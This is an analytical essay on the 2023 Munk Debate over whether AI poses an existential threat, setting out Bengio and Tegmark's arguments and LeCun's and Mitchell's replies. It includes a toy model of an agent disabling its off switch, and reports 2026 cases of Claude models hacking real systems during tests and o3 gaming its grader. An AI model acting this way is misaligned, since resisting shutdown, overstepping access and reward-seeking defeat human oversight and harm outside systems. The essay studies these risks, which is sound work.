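# Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark's case that AI poses an existential threat: the 2023 Munk Debate

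## The debate, its motion and the standard of proof

The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023, as part of a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after the speeches. It sold out Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Four researchers debated the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark defended it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell opposed it. Bengio and Tegmark argued that researchers may soon build superhuman AI, meaning AI that clearly exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, and that humanity could then lose control of it or someone could use it to cause mass harm.

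Munk Debates' event listing, *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), described Bengio as a pioneer of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. He was a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder and scientific director of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. He and his opponent LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton. LeCun was a professor at New York University and chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's owner. Tegmark, a cosmologist who had moved into machine learning, taught at MIT and was president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, studied abstraction and analogy-making in AI systems and had written a popular book on the field.

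Three months earlier OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the leading large language model (an AI system that learns by predicting text). Two public appeals followed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking for a pause in training more powerful systems. In May, Bengio, Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a short statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

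Rudyard Griffiths, the chair of the Munk Debates, moderated. Each speaker had six minutes to open and then a brief rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and closing statements. This outline comes from Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk). Von Wendt supported the motion and called his own summary heavily biased, but he found the moderation fair. Before the event, Griffiths (2023) also interviewed the four speakers separately for The Hub, a Canadian outlet of which he was executive director, and they explained their planned arguments at greater length.

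### Extinction and permanent loss of control

Griffiths took the debate's definition of existential risk from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom defines it as a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. In the interviews, Griffiths described it more plainly as the end of human civilisation, or a setback so deep that civilisation never regains its earlier course. He told Mitchell that the organisers had chosen the phrase on purpose because it was "a high bar".

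The second half of the definition helps the affirmative side because it depends on whether the damage can be undone. Even a pandemic that killed one person in ten would fall outside the definition if the survivors could rebuild. A world in which everyone was alive and well fed could still meet it if AI systems made the decisions and people could never overrule them. People who had permanently lost control could not correct a bad outcome or stop a tolerable one from turning bad. Tegmark described such a future to Griffiths as one full of economic activity that is no longer ours, and he called loss of control the first step towards extinction. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) also listed among the concerns about AI that people might lose control of systems whose goals run against human interests and survival.

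Bostrom's wording depends on what counts as *desirable* development, and someone could hold that a future under wise and kind machines would be desirable enough. Bengio and Tegmark's case therefore needs a further premise, either that people's control over their own future is part of what makes it worth having, or that a humanity with no control and no economic use would eventually fare badly. Tegmark relied on the second, telling Griffiths that if people are neither needed nor in control, it is "pretty obvious that that could end badly".

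The two sides did not always have the same threshold in mind. Mitchell described existential risk to Griffiths as something that would essentially kill off all of humanity, which leaves out half of Bostrom's definition. He then asked her about the slower scenario, in which companies and governments hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better. She said it would not happen, because people are too large a part of what AI is and she saw no evidence of systems autonomous enough to replace them. She did not say that such an outcome would fall short of an existential threat.

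### "Not zero percent"

Tegmark accepted a high bar for the harm but proposed a very low one for its probability. *Munk Debate on AI* (2025), a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes him telling the audience, "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent." By that standard, anyone who cannot rule the outcome out should vote for the motion. The motion's wording also helped him, since it contains no date and names no particular kind of AI. Mitchell had told Griffiths that she could not possibly say what AI would be like in 500 years, an admission that, read literally, already meets Tegmark's standard.

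This is also the test's flaw, because very few claims about the future have a probability of exactly zero, which makes the motion nearly trivial. *Munk Debate on AI* points out that LeCun called the risk "negligible", which is still above zero, so on a strict reading the two men had nothing to debate. The commentary suggests that a motion on slowing down research, or on publishing the most advanced models openly, would have brought out the real disagreement. Someone can accept the literal motion while thinking the risk is tiny. One reader who commented on von Wendt's post agreed that AI research and development is an existential risk, but put the chance at 0.01 percent at the very most and felt closest to LeCun of the four debaters.

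Tegmark's own estimate of the risk was much higher, above 10 percent according to von Wendt's table of the speakers' positions. The weaker claim, that the risk is not zero, was easier to defend against two sceptics. But winning on it would have achieved little, because it gives nobody a reason to pause anything, and his case for action always depended on the higher estimate.

LeCun's "negligible" was a claim about engineering. He told Griffiths that making AI safe was like making turbojets safe, and that demanding proof of safety in 2023 was like demanding safe turbojets in 1930. He said engineers would build the systems step by step, and if the systems proved impossible to make safe, "we're just not going to build it". He also said that the language models of the day were intrinsically unsafe, that better designs would replace them within five years, and that he had a safe design in mind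 that nobody had yet built, so "we don't know if it works". That last concession is hard to reconcile with "negligible". An engineer may well be right to expect an untested design to work, but that expectation is still an uncertain forecast.

LeCun and his opponents disagreed partly because they made different assumptions about future safety work. LeCun counted that work into his estimate and found little risk left over, while Bengio and Tegmark asked what would happen if people did not take the danger seriously enough to do it. *Munk Debate on AI* quotes Bengio saying on stage that LeCun's proposals for safe AI meant "that there is a problem that needs to be fixed". That is a fair point, but it establishes only that a problem exists, and leaves open whether the fix is as routine as LeCun thought.

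Mitchell's objection was about evidence. She acknowledged the recent advances but refused to extrapolate from them to what she called "unfounded speculations" about superhuman AI. She had also looked into newspaper reports that GPT-4 had hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (an online test meant to keep out bots) and lied to the worker about why it needed help. She told Griffiths that a person had steered the model with prompts, suggested the hiring site and typed everything in, while GPT-4 had no access to the web. If the best-known anecdote of machine deception was that much weaker than reported, she had grounds to ask what evidence supported the larger claims.

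Her standard is a good one for reports about existing systems, but it is harder to say whether it suits a danger that has not yet happened. A few days after the debate, one defender of the motion asked readers to picture astronomers watching an alien fleet draw nearer each year. Nobody has data on alien fleets or could test a model of how they behave, yet it would be absurd to treat the threat as negligible until someone produced a tested model. A danger can be credible before there is a validated quantitative model of it, and people then have to reason from the limited evidence they have.

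The reply defeats the strictest form of Mitchell's demand, but it still supplies no scraps of evidence. In the discussion that followed, another reader pointed out that the public would believe astronomers about a giant meteor because several space agencies could each calculate its orbit and publish their working, whereas AI forecasters have no independent groups of comparable standing. Bengio did offer Griffiths evidence for one step in the argument. He cited long experience in economics and in reinforcement learning (training by reward) that it is very hard to make an agent do what one intended. This is real evidence that instructions often misfire, but several further steps lie between that and the end of civilisation, and the two sides disagreed about how probable those steps are.

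### The asteroid and the size of the number

According to von Wendt, LeCun said during the debate that the risk from AI was about the same as the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity. According to a comment on von Wendt's post, Tegmark put the asteroid risk at 1 in 100 million, and Mitchell declined to give a number.

A simple calculation, for illustration only, shows how much hangs on this. Take a world population of 8 billion and multiply it by the chance that everyone dies:

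| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million (the asteroid figure) | 80 |
| 0.01 percent (the reader close to LeCun) | 800,000 |
| 10 percent (the floor of Tegmark's estimate) | 800 million |

At the top of the table, AI is a smaller problem than one bad weekend of traffic deaths in a large country, while at the bottom it matters more than nearly every other public policy issue. Both probabilities are "not zero percent", though they differ by a factor of ten million. The calculation leaves out future generations and any future in which people survive but lose control, so it understates the stakes under Bostrom's definition at every level. It also doesn't specify a time period, and a probability means little without one. If the asteroid figure is yearly, the chance over a century is about 1 in a million, and the 80 expected deaths become 8,000.

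### Bengio's poll and the argument from small probabilities

Two days after the debate Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, set out a way to reach a number by smaller steps. Instead of asking people how likely a catastrophe is, he asked them to judge four statements, each on the assumption that society and regulation do not change in any relevant way:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
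- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong drive to preserve itself.
- D: given A, and B or C, existing defences will protect us.

If P(X) is the probability that statement X is true, the risk of catastrophe is approximately P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming for simplicity that they are independent once A is true. The last term is the chance that the defences fail.

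Suppose, again for illustration, that a worried respondent answers 50, 90, 50 and 90 percent. The middle term is then 95 percent and the result is about 4.8 percent. If a sceptic answers 5, 50, 10 and 99 percent, the middle term falls to 55 percent and the result to about 0.03 percent, or 1 in 3,600. That risk is small, but it is 27,500 times the asteroid figure. To get down to 1 in 100 million with the same first three answers, the sceptic would have to believe that existing defences would fail only about once in 2.75 million such cases. Respondents can reach a very low total only if they are nearly certain about at least one step, and they have to identify that step when they answer the poll.

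It also separates the two opponents. Mitchell mainly doubted A. LeCun expected human-level AI eventually, so his confidence had to come from C and D. He told Griffiths that engineers would build machines with no wish to dominate, and that the well-meaning majority would have more powerful AI than criminals.

The formula has limits as a test of the motion. It gives the probability of something broader than an existential catastrophe, because Bengio counts severe damage to human rights and democracy as catastrophic, alongside mass death. It also leaves out futures in which competition pushes people to hand over control to AI, because this could happen without anyone giving a machine a bad instruction.

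Bengio proposed averaging the result over the answers of many experts. This favours the worried side, because one high estimate can greatly raise the average. If nine experts out of ten put the risk at 1 in 100 million and the tenth puts it at 10 percent, the average is 1 percent. A critic could say that the tenth expert is mistaken and deserves less weight. Bengio would need to reply that nobody yet knows which expert is mistaken, and he did stress that progress in language models had surprised the field, himself included.

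From there he argued that even a small probability deserves attention when the harm is large enough, just as societies prepare for pandemics without knowing when the next one will come. He called this "agnostic prudence". Taken alone, the argument would demand attention for any sufficiently terrible story, however improbable. It is persuasive if the risk is about as likely as a house fire, but much less so if it is about as likely as LeCun's asteroid. Mitchell also told Griffiths that talk of extinction could distort how people think about AI and deprive humanity of some of its benefits.

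Few solid estimates were available for such a poll in June 2023. Von Wendt at first listed Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10 to 50 percent. According to a correction beneath the post, evidently from Bengio, the range was for the arrival of superhuman AI, roughly the subject of statement A, and came from a show of hands among reinforcement-learning researchers at a workshop, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety.

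## How soon human-level AI might come, and why they would not wait

The comment correcting the 10 to 50 percent figure was Bengio's own, since it also appears on his forum user page. Von Wendt thanked him and changed the table in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Even corrected, the figure is weak evidence, because Bengio did not say how many people were in the room or by what date they expected superhuman AI, and 10 percent by 2030 would mean something very different from 10 percent by 2100. He did give dates for his own forecast and explained his reasoning.

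### From brains to superhuman AI

Bengio told Griffiths that the brain is a biological machine, so he was almost sure that people would eventually build machines to match it. Mitchell conceded on stage that human-level AI was possible in principle, according to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-written summary of the recording. Neither point settles much about timing, because something possible could still be centuries away.

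He then argued, following Hinton, that a machine with human abilities would not stay at the human level for long. Speech carries about 39 bits per second. At that rate, it would take about 13,000 years to read out a network with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned) of 16 bits each. Computers can copy what they have learned directly from one to another, so many copies of one system can study different material and pool the results. Together they can read far more than any person could in a lifetime.

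Bengio changed his mind about when human-level AI might come because GPT-4 had apparently taken so little to achieve. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he recalled that he first searched ChatGPT for failures and found some, but within a month or two was more impressed by how well it worked. GPT-4 then reasoned visibly better, and he thought its makers had probably changed nothing fundamental beyond using more computing power and more or better data. He had to infer this because OpenAI had not published the design. LeCun, by contrast, told Griffiths that researchers had seen this progress coming for two or three years and that every exponential eventually flattens out, though he admitted that this one had lasted longer than expected.

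Bengio agreed that AI still lacked System 2, psychology's term for slow, deliberate reasoning, as opposed to the quick intuition of System 1. He told Griffiths that GPT-4 gave answers without the checking a careful person would do. He had spent more than two years on a method that might close this gap, and he thought closing it could take a few years or several decades.

In his FAQ, Bengio estimated with 95 percent confidence that superhuman AI was 5 to 20 years away. He had previously thought it would take 20 to 100 years. His August essay gives the same 5 to 20 years for human-level AI, with 90 percent confidence. Using the same range for both makes sense only if superhuman AI follows soon after human-level AI, as Hinton's point about copying implies.

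The FAQ also takes up the objection that researchers who solve one problem usually find another behind it. Bengio accepted this, but replied that companies were putting billions of dollars into AI, that people were already working on every known gap, and that nobody could be sure another obstacle remained. Bengio, one of the field's founders, had revised his own estimate from "decades to centuries" to as little as five years within a few months, which is also a reason to doubt the reliability of expert forecasts, including his new one.

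### Failed forecasts and what language leaves out

Mitchell said that people had wrongly predicted superhuman machines in the 1950s and 1960s, and she thought they were wrong again. Tegmark pointed to the opposite error, telling Griffiths that only three years earlier most AI researchers had thought machines were decades away from mastering language. Forecasts from a field that has erred in both directions should have wide error bars, and that uncertainty supports Bengio's case more than Mitchell's. The defender of the motion who had imagined the alien fleet made a similar point. Thirty years before the debate, deep learning was an obscure corner of AI and people boasted of home computers with 8 megabytes of memory, so nobody should be 99 percent sure what the field will fail to do in the next thirty.

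Her other argument was that a system that learns only from text will miss much of what people learn through experience. People have bodies, she told Griffiths, and from infancy they poke at the world to see what happens. Much of what they learn this way never gets written down. Gans, an economist who attended the debate, similarly took her main point to be that intelligence depends on belonging to a biological and social world, in *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*.

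LeCun quantified a similar idea at Davos in January 2025, in a session transcribed in the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*. He estimated that a large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of about three bytes each, or roughly 10^14 bytes, which would take a person several hundred thousand years to read. A four-year-old has received about the same amount of data through the eyes, which send the brain about two megabytes per second, over about 16,000 waking hours. LeCun concluded that training on text alone would never produce human-level AI.

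The comparison makes Bengio's remark that machines can read the whole internet somewhat less persuasive. But it is crude, because most of what the eye sees in one second repeats what it saw the second before, and it is an argument against text-only training rather than against AI in general. Bengio also had a reply that does not require machines to understand the physical world. He wrote in the FAQ that an AI system hopeless at robotics but very good with language could still manipulate people or pay them to act for it.

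People can also easily mistake a fault in a product for a limit of the technology. In a public discussion with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Mitchell gave the example of asking ChatGPT to draw a room without an elephant. It drew one with an elephant and assured the user that there was none. Their *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype* records Narayanan's explanation that the chatbot was separate from the image generator and could not see the picture. A better connection between the two could fix this.

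### Turbojets and the "blast radius"

LeCun did expect human-level AI, and he trusted gradual engineering to make it safe, as it had made turbojets safe. During the debate, he described first building a system about as smart as a mouse, making sure it behaved, and only then building a smarter one. *Munk Debate on AI* defends him and suggests that this empirical, step-by-step approach may be the most realistic route to safety.

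He reminded Griffiths of the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s as evidence that people give up on designs that stay dangerous. These included Project Orion, an American plan for a spacecraft driven by atomic explosions. But a 1963 treaty against nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space did much to end Orion, so the example supports government limits at least as well as it supports trust in engineers.

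Tegmark argued against step-by-step safety in his opening speech, before LeCun had spoken, because LeCun had already defended it in a tweet. Tegmark said that as technology becomes more powerful, its "blast radius" grows, meaning that one accident or malicious act can do more damage. His examples went from rocks to bombs to nuclear and biological weapons, and finally to superhuman AI. When a turbojet fails, it may kill a few hundred people, and investigators then study the wreckage and change the design. That method stops working once a single failure can kill everyone, because no one would survive to investigate it.

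If each new generation of AI carried, say, a 1 percent chance of a failure that nobody survived, twenty generations would carry a chance of about 18 percent. Developing AI in small steps reduces the total risk only if engineers learn what to fix from earlier, survivable failures. The dispute therefore depends on whether weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. LeCun assumed that they mostly do. But a mouse-level system cannot deceive its testers or design its own successor, so its passing every test is little evidence that a system that can do those things is safe.

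This also works only if the steps are small, and Bengio doubted that they would be. In the FAQ, he worried most that somebody would find a better algorithm, run it on existing computing power, and get a sudden jump in intelligence. Gans thought such jumps unlikely. He argued that an AI system about to upgrade itself would worry, as people do, that the new version might compete with it, and would therefore go slowly or stop. His argument assumes that the machine cares about its own future and is free to refuse the upgrade, but a company racing its rivals might carry it out anyway.

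The list of weapons shows that people have built increasingly destructive things, but whether AI belongs on it depends on the earlier argument about superhuman AI. In the discussion of *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, one participant thought Tegmark may have meant the examples only to prime the audience.

### Acting before anyone knows the date

One speaker compared the situation to sailing towards a waterfall. In this comparison, Bengio was warning about the drop, Mitchell doubted that there was a waterfall, and LeCun was confident of finding a solution closer to the edge.

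Bengio had once thought it was too early to regulate AI. One question in the FAQ is whether anyone could have written aircraft safety rules before the Wright brothers flew. He answered that ChatGPT already had more than 100 million users, so AI was well past that stage. People also control some dangers without knowing their exact form. International rules on biological agents, for instance, do not depend on which pathogen someone might use. He admitted that it is hard to write good regulations for systems that do not yet exist.

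His main reason for starting early was that societies are slow to act. He pointed out to Griffiths how many decades people had taken "to do not much against climate change", and said that the work should begin whether superhuman AI was three years away or thirty. If, for example, good safeguards take fifteen years to build and superhuman AI could arrive in five to twenty, people who wait until the date is clear will probably be too late. This reasoning is stronger for research and monitoring, which cost little if the danger turns out to be distant, than for a long halt, which would cost a great deal.

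In the August essay, Bengio borrowed an example from 1939, when Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 percent and thought the conservative thing was to play it down. Leo Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume that it would happen and take precautions. Bengio wanted AI researchers to keep Fermi's caution about claiming too much, but to follow Szilard when deciding what to do. The example favors Bengio's side because the chain reaction worked, and people rarely tell stories about 10 percent possibilities that came to nothing.

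Most of that essay is about why able colleagues disagreed so sharply. Bengio had read Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) before it was published and understood the danger intellectually, but he still felt good about his work. He suggested that people who have built a career on AI find it painful to think that it might do great harm, so they look for reassuring arguments. He included himself, saying he was probably still biased, and criticised both certainty about doom and ridicule of other people's fears.

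Tegmark (2023) was less gentle in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, published in TIME that April, which compared the public response to AI with the film *Don't Look Up*, in which people shrug off an approaching comet. He argued that governments would probably try to deflect a real asteroid, while the threat from superhuman AI met with denial, mockery and resignation, even though half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. In TIME's article *Max Tegmark* that September, he said that AI had grown more powerful faster than he expected and that regulation had come more slowly. The comparison is a good argument against complacency, but it doesn't answer Mitchell, because the film's astronomers can see the comet and calculate when it will hit, and she was asking for that kind of evidence.

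Some of Bengio's allies thought his case relied too much on superhuman AI arriving soon. The writer who had imagined the alien fleet complained that Bengio came very near to conceding on stage that people should worry only if superhuman AI was less than twenty years away. The writer observed that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the earth in 2123, nobody would hesitate to call it an existential threat. Bengio's phrase "three years or 30 years" shows that he did not hold that view. Still, he spent much of his time on ChatGPT and GPT-4, and an audience could easily have concluded that his whole case depended on them.

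### The forecasts in late 2026

LeCun made the boldest prediction when he bet against autoregressive language models, which produce text one token at a time. His five-year bet runs until June 2028, and with about eighteen months left, these models are still at the centre of the industry. At Davos he gave them another three to five years, which moved his outer deadline to January 2030, and said they could not reason or carry out complex planning.

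That description is now outdated. Developers train language models to reason through a problem before answering, and to plan and carry out long software tasks as agents. This work happens on computers, so it doesn't settle whether LeCun and Mitchell were right about understanding the physical world.

Bengio did better by naming reasoning as the gap and writing in the FAQ that "minor algorithmic changes" might close the rest of it within a few years. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, gave a similar account in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (2025). She considered even the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, a big improvement on earlier designs rather than a change of paradigm. She said that progress has come from many small and medium-sized advances, and that researchers inside the companies believed they had several new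 things to scale up, including training for reasoning.

It is too early to judge Bengio's forecast. In August 2023 he was 90 percent confident that human-level AI would arrive between August 2028 and August 2043. If the remaining 10 percent is split evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave it about a 5 percent chance of arriving before August 2028. An arrival that early would suggest that his dates were too late.

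A shorter forecast that Tegmark relied on has already failed. He told Griffiths that many people expected superhuman AI in two years or even one, and used this to dismiss the idea that these were early days. It had not arrived by June 2025. Mitchell's forecast is harder to judge because she spoke of the foreseeable future without giving a number of years.

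## Three routes to catastrophe: misaligned goals, misuse and competition

Tegmark told Griffiths that superhuman AI could lead to catastrophe in three ways. An AI system might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, someone might order an obedient system to kill, or people might hand over their work and decisions to AI because those who refused would lose to those who did not. An answer to one of these arguments often fails against the others. For example, making AI perfectly obedient would address the first but would not stop a murderer from using it.

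### Misaligned goals

Tegmark compared this danger to what people have done to other species. People cut down rainforest to make money, he told Griffiths, and the animals that lived there died out as a by-product, not because anyone hated them.

An AI system could end up with such a goal because its makers have to train it on something they can measure. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* gives the example of a social media app, which can easily measure how long people keep scrolling but not whether their lives are going well. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published a month before the debate, Bengio compared AI systems to corporations. Society wants corporations to produce useful goods, so it tells them to maximise profit within the law. This works fairly well, but some find it cheaper to pollute and pay the fine, and others lobby to change the law. He argued that more powerful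 corporations find more loopholes, so a small mismatch between the intended goal and the one given can do more damage as an AI system gets stronger.

Self-preservation makes the mismatch worse. Bengio told Griffiths that an agent with almost any goal needs to survive long enough to achieve it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine that can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off. Bengio said such an agent may then need to control its surroundings, including the people in them.

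A toy calculation with invented numbers shows that an agent can have a reason to prevent its own shutdown without fearing death. The agent scores 1 for finishing its task and 0 otherwise. There is a 20 percent chance that someone will switch it off first, so its expected score is 0.80. If it can prevent the shutdown by giving up 0.05 points, its expected score is 0.95. Preventing shutdown therefore gives a higher expected score whatever the task is, and would still do so if the chance of shutdown were only 6 percent.

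The toy model assumes that the agent knows about the off switch, can always disable it, cares only about its expected score and loses nothing for disobeying. Suppose that disabling the switch sometimes fails, and that people always shut the agent down after a failed attempt. Trying then improves the agent's expected score only if it works more than 85 percent of the time. A weak agent that would succeed half the time has an expected score of 0.45 if it tries, so it leaves the switch alone. A stronger agent that would succeed 95 percent of the time has an expected score of 0.90 if it tries, so it does. Both agents have the same goal, but testers who had seen only the weak one would think it safe, which is a problem for LeCun's plan to start with a mouse-level system.

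Designers could give a shutdown a score of 1 as well. The agent would then have no reason to prevent it, but when the task is hard, it may score better by getting itself switched off. Designers could also heavily penalize interfering with the switch, but this would work only if they could define interference. For example, the agent might leave the switch alone but persuade its operators not to use it.

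### The argument in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*

Bengio set out the argument more formally in the essay than he could on stage. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. "Autonomous" and "goal-directed" mean that the system sets goals of its own, possibly as steps towards goals that people gave it, and can act on them. The argument then has two hypotheses and three claims:

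- Hypothesis 1: human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because brains are biological machines.
- Hypothesis 2: a computer that could learn as well as a person would generally surpass people, because of its technical advantages.
- Claim 1: given both hypotheses, someone could build an autonomous, goal-directed, superhuman AI.
- Claim 2: such a system would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
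- Claim 3: someone could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as the principles behind superhuman AI were known.

If one accepts the hypotheses, the claims are hard to reject, partly because the claims are modest. Claim 2 follows almost directly from the definitions, as Bengio acknowledged, and Claim 3 is only that such a system *could* exist. He conceded that it might never exist, or might do no harm if it did. He also wrote little in the essay about whether people with powerful AI of their own could stop a rogue system. He added that step a month later, as statement D in the poll in his FAQ.

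Tegmark began with misaligned goals, while Bengio's essay begins with people who deliberately build a rogue AI, because he thought this scenario was the fastest and the simplest to understand. He called accidental misalignment "less well understood".

### Mitchell's "dumb superintelligence"

In his essay, Bengio imagines that people ask an AI system to fix climate change and it designs a virus to kill most of them, because the instructions did not make clear what counted as harm. According to Video Highlight, Mitchell argued on stage that such stories rest on the fallacy of a "dumb superintelligence". She said a machine could not be smarter than people in every respect and still fail to see that they want to survive its solution to climate change. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she had made a similar argument in an earlier podcast debate with Russell,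 saying that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant even when their instructions were incomplete.

This is a good objection to the virus story as Bengio told it, but the story doesn't depend on the machine misunderstanding us. One reader of *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* thought the two men had missed the obvious reply that the machine would understand what we wanted and not care. A con artist, for example, understands that the victim wants to keep the money and takes it anyway. The general idea, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Another reader accepted the thesis but thought it proved very little. LeCun could agree that a brilliant machine with terrible goals is possible and still expect engineers to give machines good goals without much trouble.

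Mitchell also said it would make no sense to give unchecked autonomy and resources to an AI that lacked such basic understanding. That may be true, but people can give a system access by mistake.

### LeCun's obedient machines

LeCun denied that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He told Griffiths that people have that wish because they evolved as a social species with a hierarchy, like baboons and chimpanzees, whereas orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody. He added that the smartest people are generally not the ones who want to be leaders. Even if he is right, this does little to answer the toy case, where the agent has no wish to dominate and disables the switch because that raises its score.

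Gans asked why a superhuman machine would bother to kill people. He argued that a war would bring heavy losses, that most of the universe's resources lie elsewhere, and that a patient machine would not destroy a planet it might later need. But he granted that it might use "some other control mechanisms" on people. Permanent control of that kind would still be an existential catastrophe under the debate's definition.

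LeCun's main answer was a design he called objective-driven AI. Such a system uses a model of the world to predict the results of its actions, then chooses the actions that best meet its objectives within fixed safety limits. He also wanted to hard-wire emotions such as empathy into it.

Six weeks before the debate, Byrnes (2023) examined this design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun had introduced the design in a 2022 paper, which gave the machine an "intrinsic cost", a fixed measure of discomfort that it tries to keep low. He suggested that the measure might include hunger, pain and curiosity, as well as pleasure in human company and praise. Byrnes argued that some of these drives work against human control. A machine that dislikes a low battery, and suspects that people may not recharge it, has a reason to make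 sure they can't refuse. Removing hunger from the list would not be enough, because a machine that wants to design better solar cells has similar reasons.

LeCun's paper covers the kinder drives in a few phrases, so Byrnes tried to work out how someone might build them. People could watch video from the robot and rate from 1 to 10 how happy the nearby humans were, or how much they were praising it. Engineers could then train a network to predict these ratings and install it permanently in the robot. But a robot that strapped people to beds and gave them endless heroin might get excellent ratings, since its victims would be blissful and grateful. Byrnes argued that nobody had a strong reason to believe the robot would not do this, though he did not insist that it would do exactly this.

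That is a serious gap in a design meant to make the risk negligible, though it may be possible to close. One reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to LeCun's design that might fix it. LeCun has kept to the general approach and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up. Brown University (2026) reported a talk in which he said that it might be dangerous for a system to act without being able to predict the consequences. He is probably right, but prediction alone does not make a system obedient. The agent in the toy case disables the switch because it can predict a shutdown.

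### What AI systems did in 2026

Bengio and Tegmark had to argue mostly from analogies and thought experiments, but some direct evidence now exists. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Each model had to find a piece of secret text on a target machine. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

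In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. To register an account, it needed an email address, which required a phone number, so it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When that failed, it found a free email provider. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

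Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the episode was a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic reran the episode from various points, changing what the model saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This partly supports the reply to Mitchell, because the model's understanding improved more than its behaviour did. Another Claude model stopped its attack once it realised that the target was real, but continued in most reruns.

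The search for money to pay for a phone number is a small example of the subgoals Bengio described, since nobody had asked for it but it helped with the task. The rest of the argument gets less support, because Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight, and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It attributed the behaviour to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards carrying on. That finding covers only these four cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

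These cases also differ from the CAPTCHA story that Mitchell had rightly played down. A person typed in every step for GPT-4 in that story, while the Claude models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run with no person taking a turn.

The other evidence comes from a study of training, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether models learn to do what their developers want or what they believe the grader, the automated process that scores their answers, rewards. The two usually coincide, so a model's behaviour doesn't show which it is following. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other said the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that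 it could complete only by breaking a promise.

They tried this on two versions of OpenAI's o3 from the same training run, neither of which had received safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

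The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version could be very honest, but only depending on what it predicted would score well. Bengio's essay had warned of a similar problem, in which an AI learns to pursue the reward itself and disregards its makers' other wishes. The result is weak evidence about finished products, which do get safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. It still counts against LeCun's confidence that engineers can tell from good behaviour in testing when a system is safe, since a model that does whatever its grader rewards will also behave well in the test.

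### Malicious use

Even if engineers solved all these problems, Tegmark told Griffiths, an obedient superhuman AI would still do whatever its owner asked. Some mass shooters want to kill as many people as possible, and he expected many of them to tell the AI to do that. Bengio thought it "almost certain" that once such systems were powerful and easy to get, someone would misuse them, deliberately or through misunderstanding.

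In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio argued that this situation would be new. Murderous people have always existed, but they are fairly rare and generally lack the means to do worldwide harm. A nuclear bomb takes enormous capital and expertise and destroys one city or region, while software is much easier to copy. He noted that users had gotten around ChatGPT's restrictions within a few months, and that cheaper hardware and openly shared models would let any hacker write new instructions for a powerful system.

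LeCun replied to Griffiths that people have misused technology since somebody first picked up a bone, and that they have always found countermeasures. He argued that the good people will have more powerful AI because they are more numerous and better funded. His example was social media companies, which use AI to take down violent content and terrorist propaganda.

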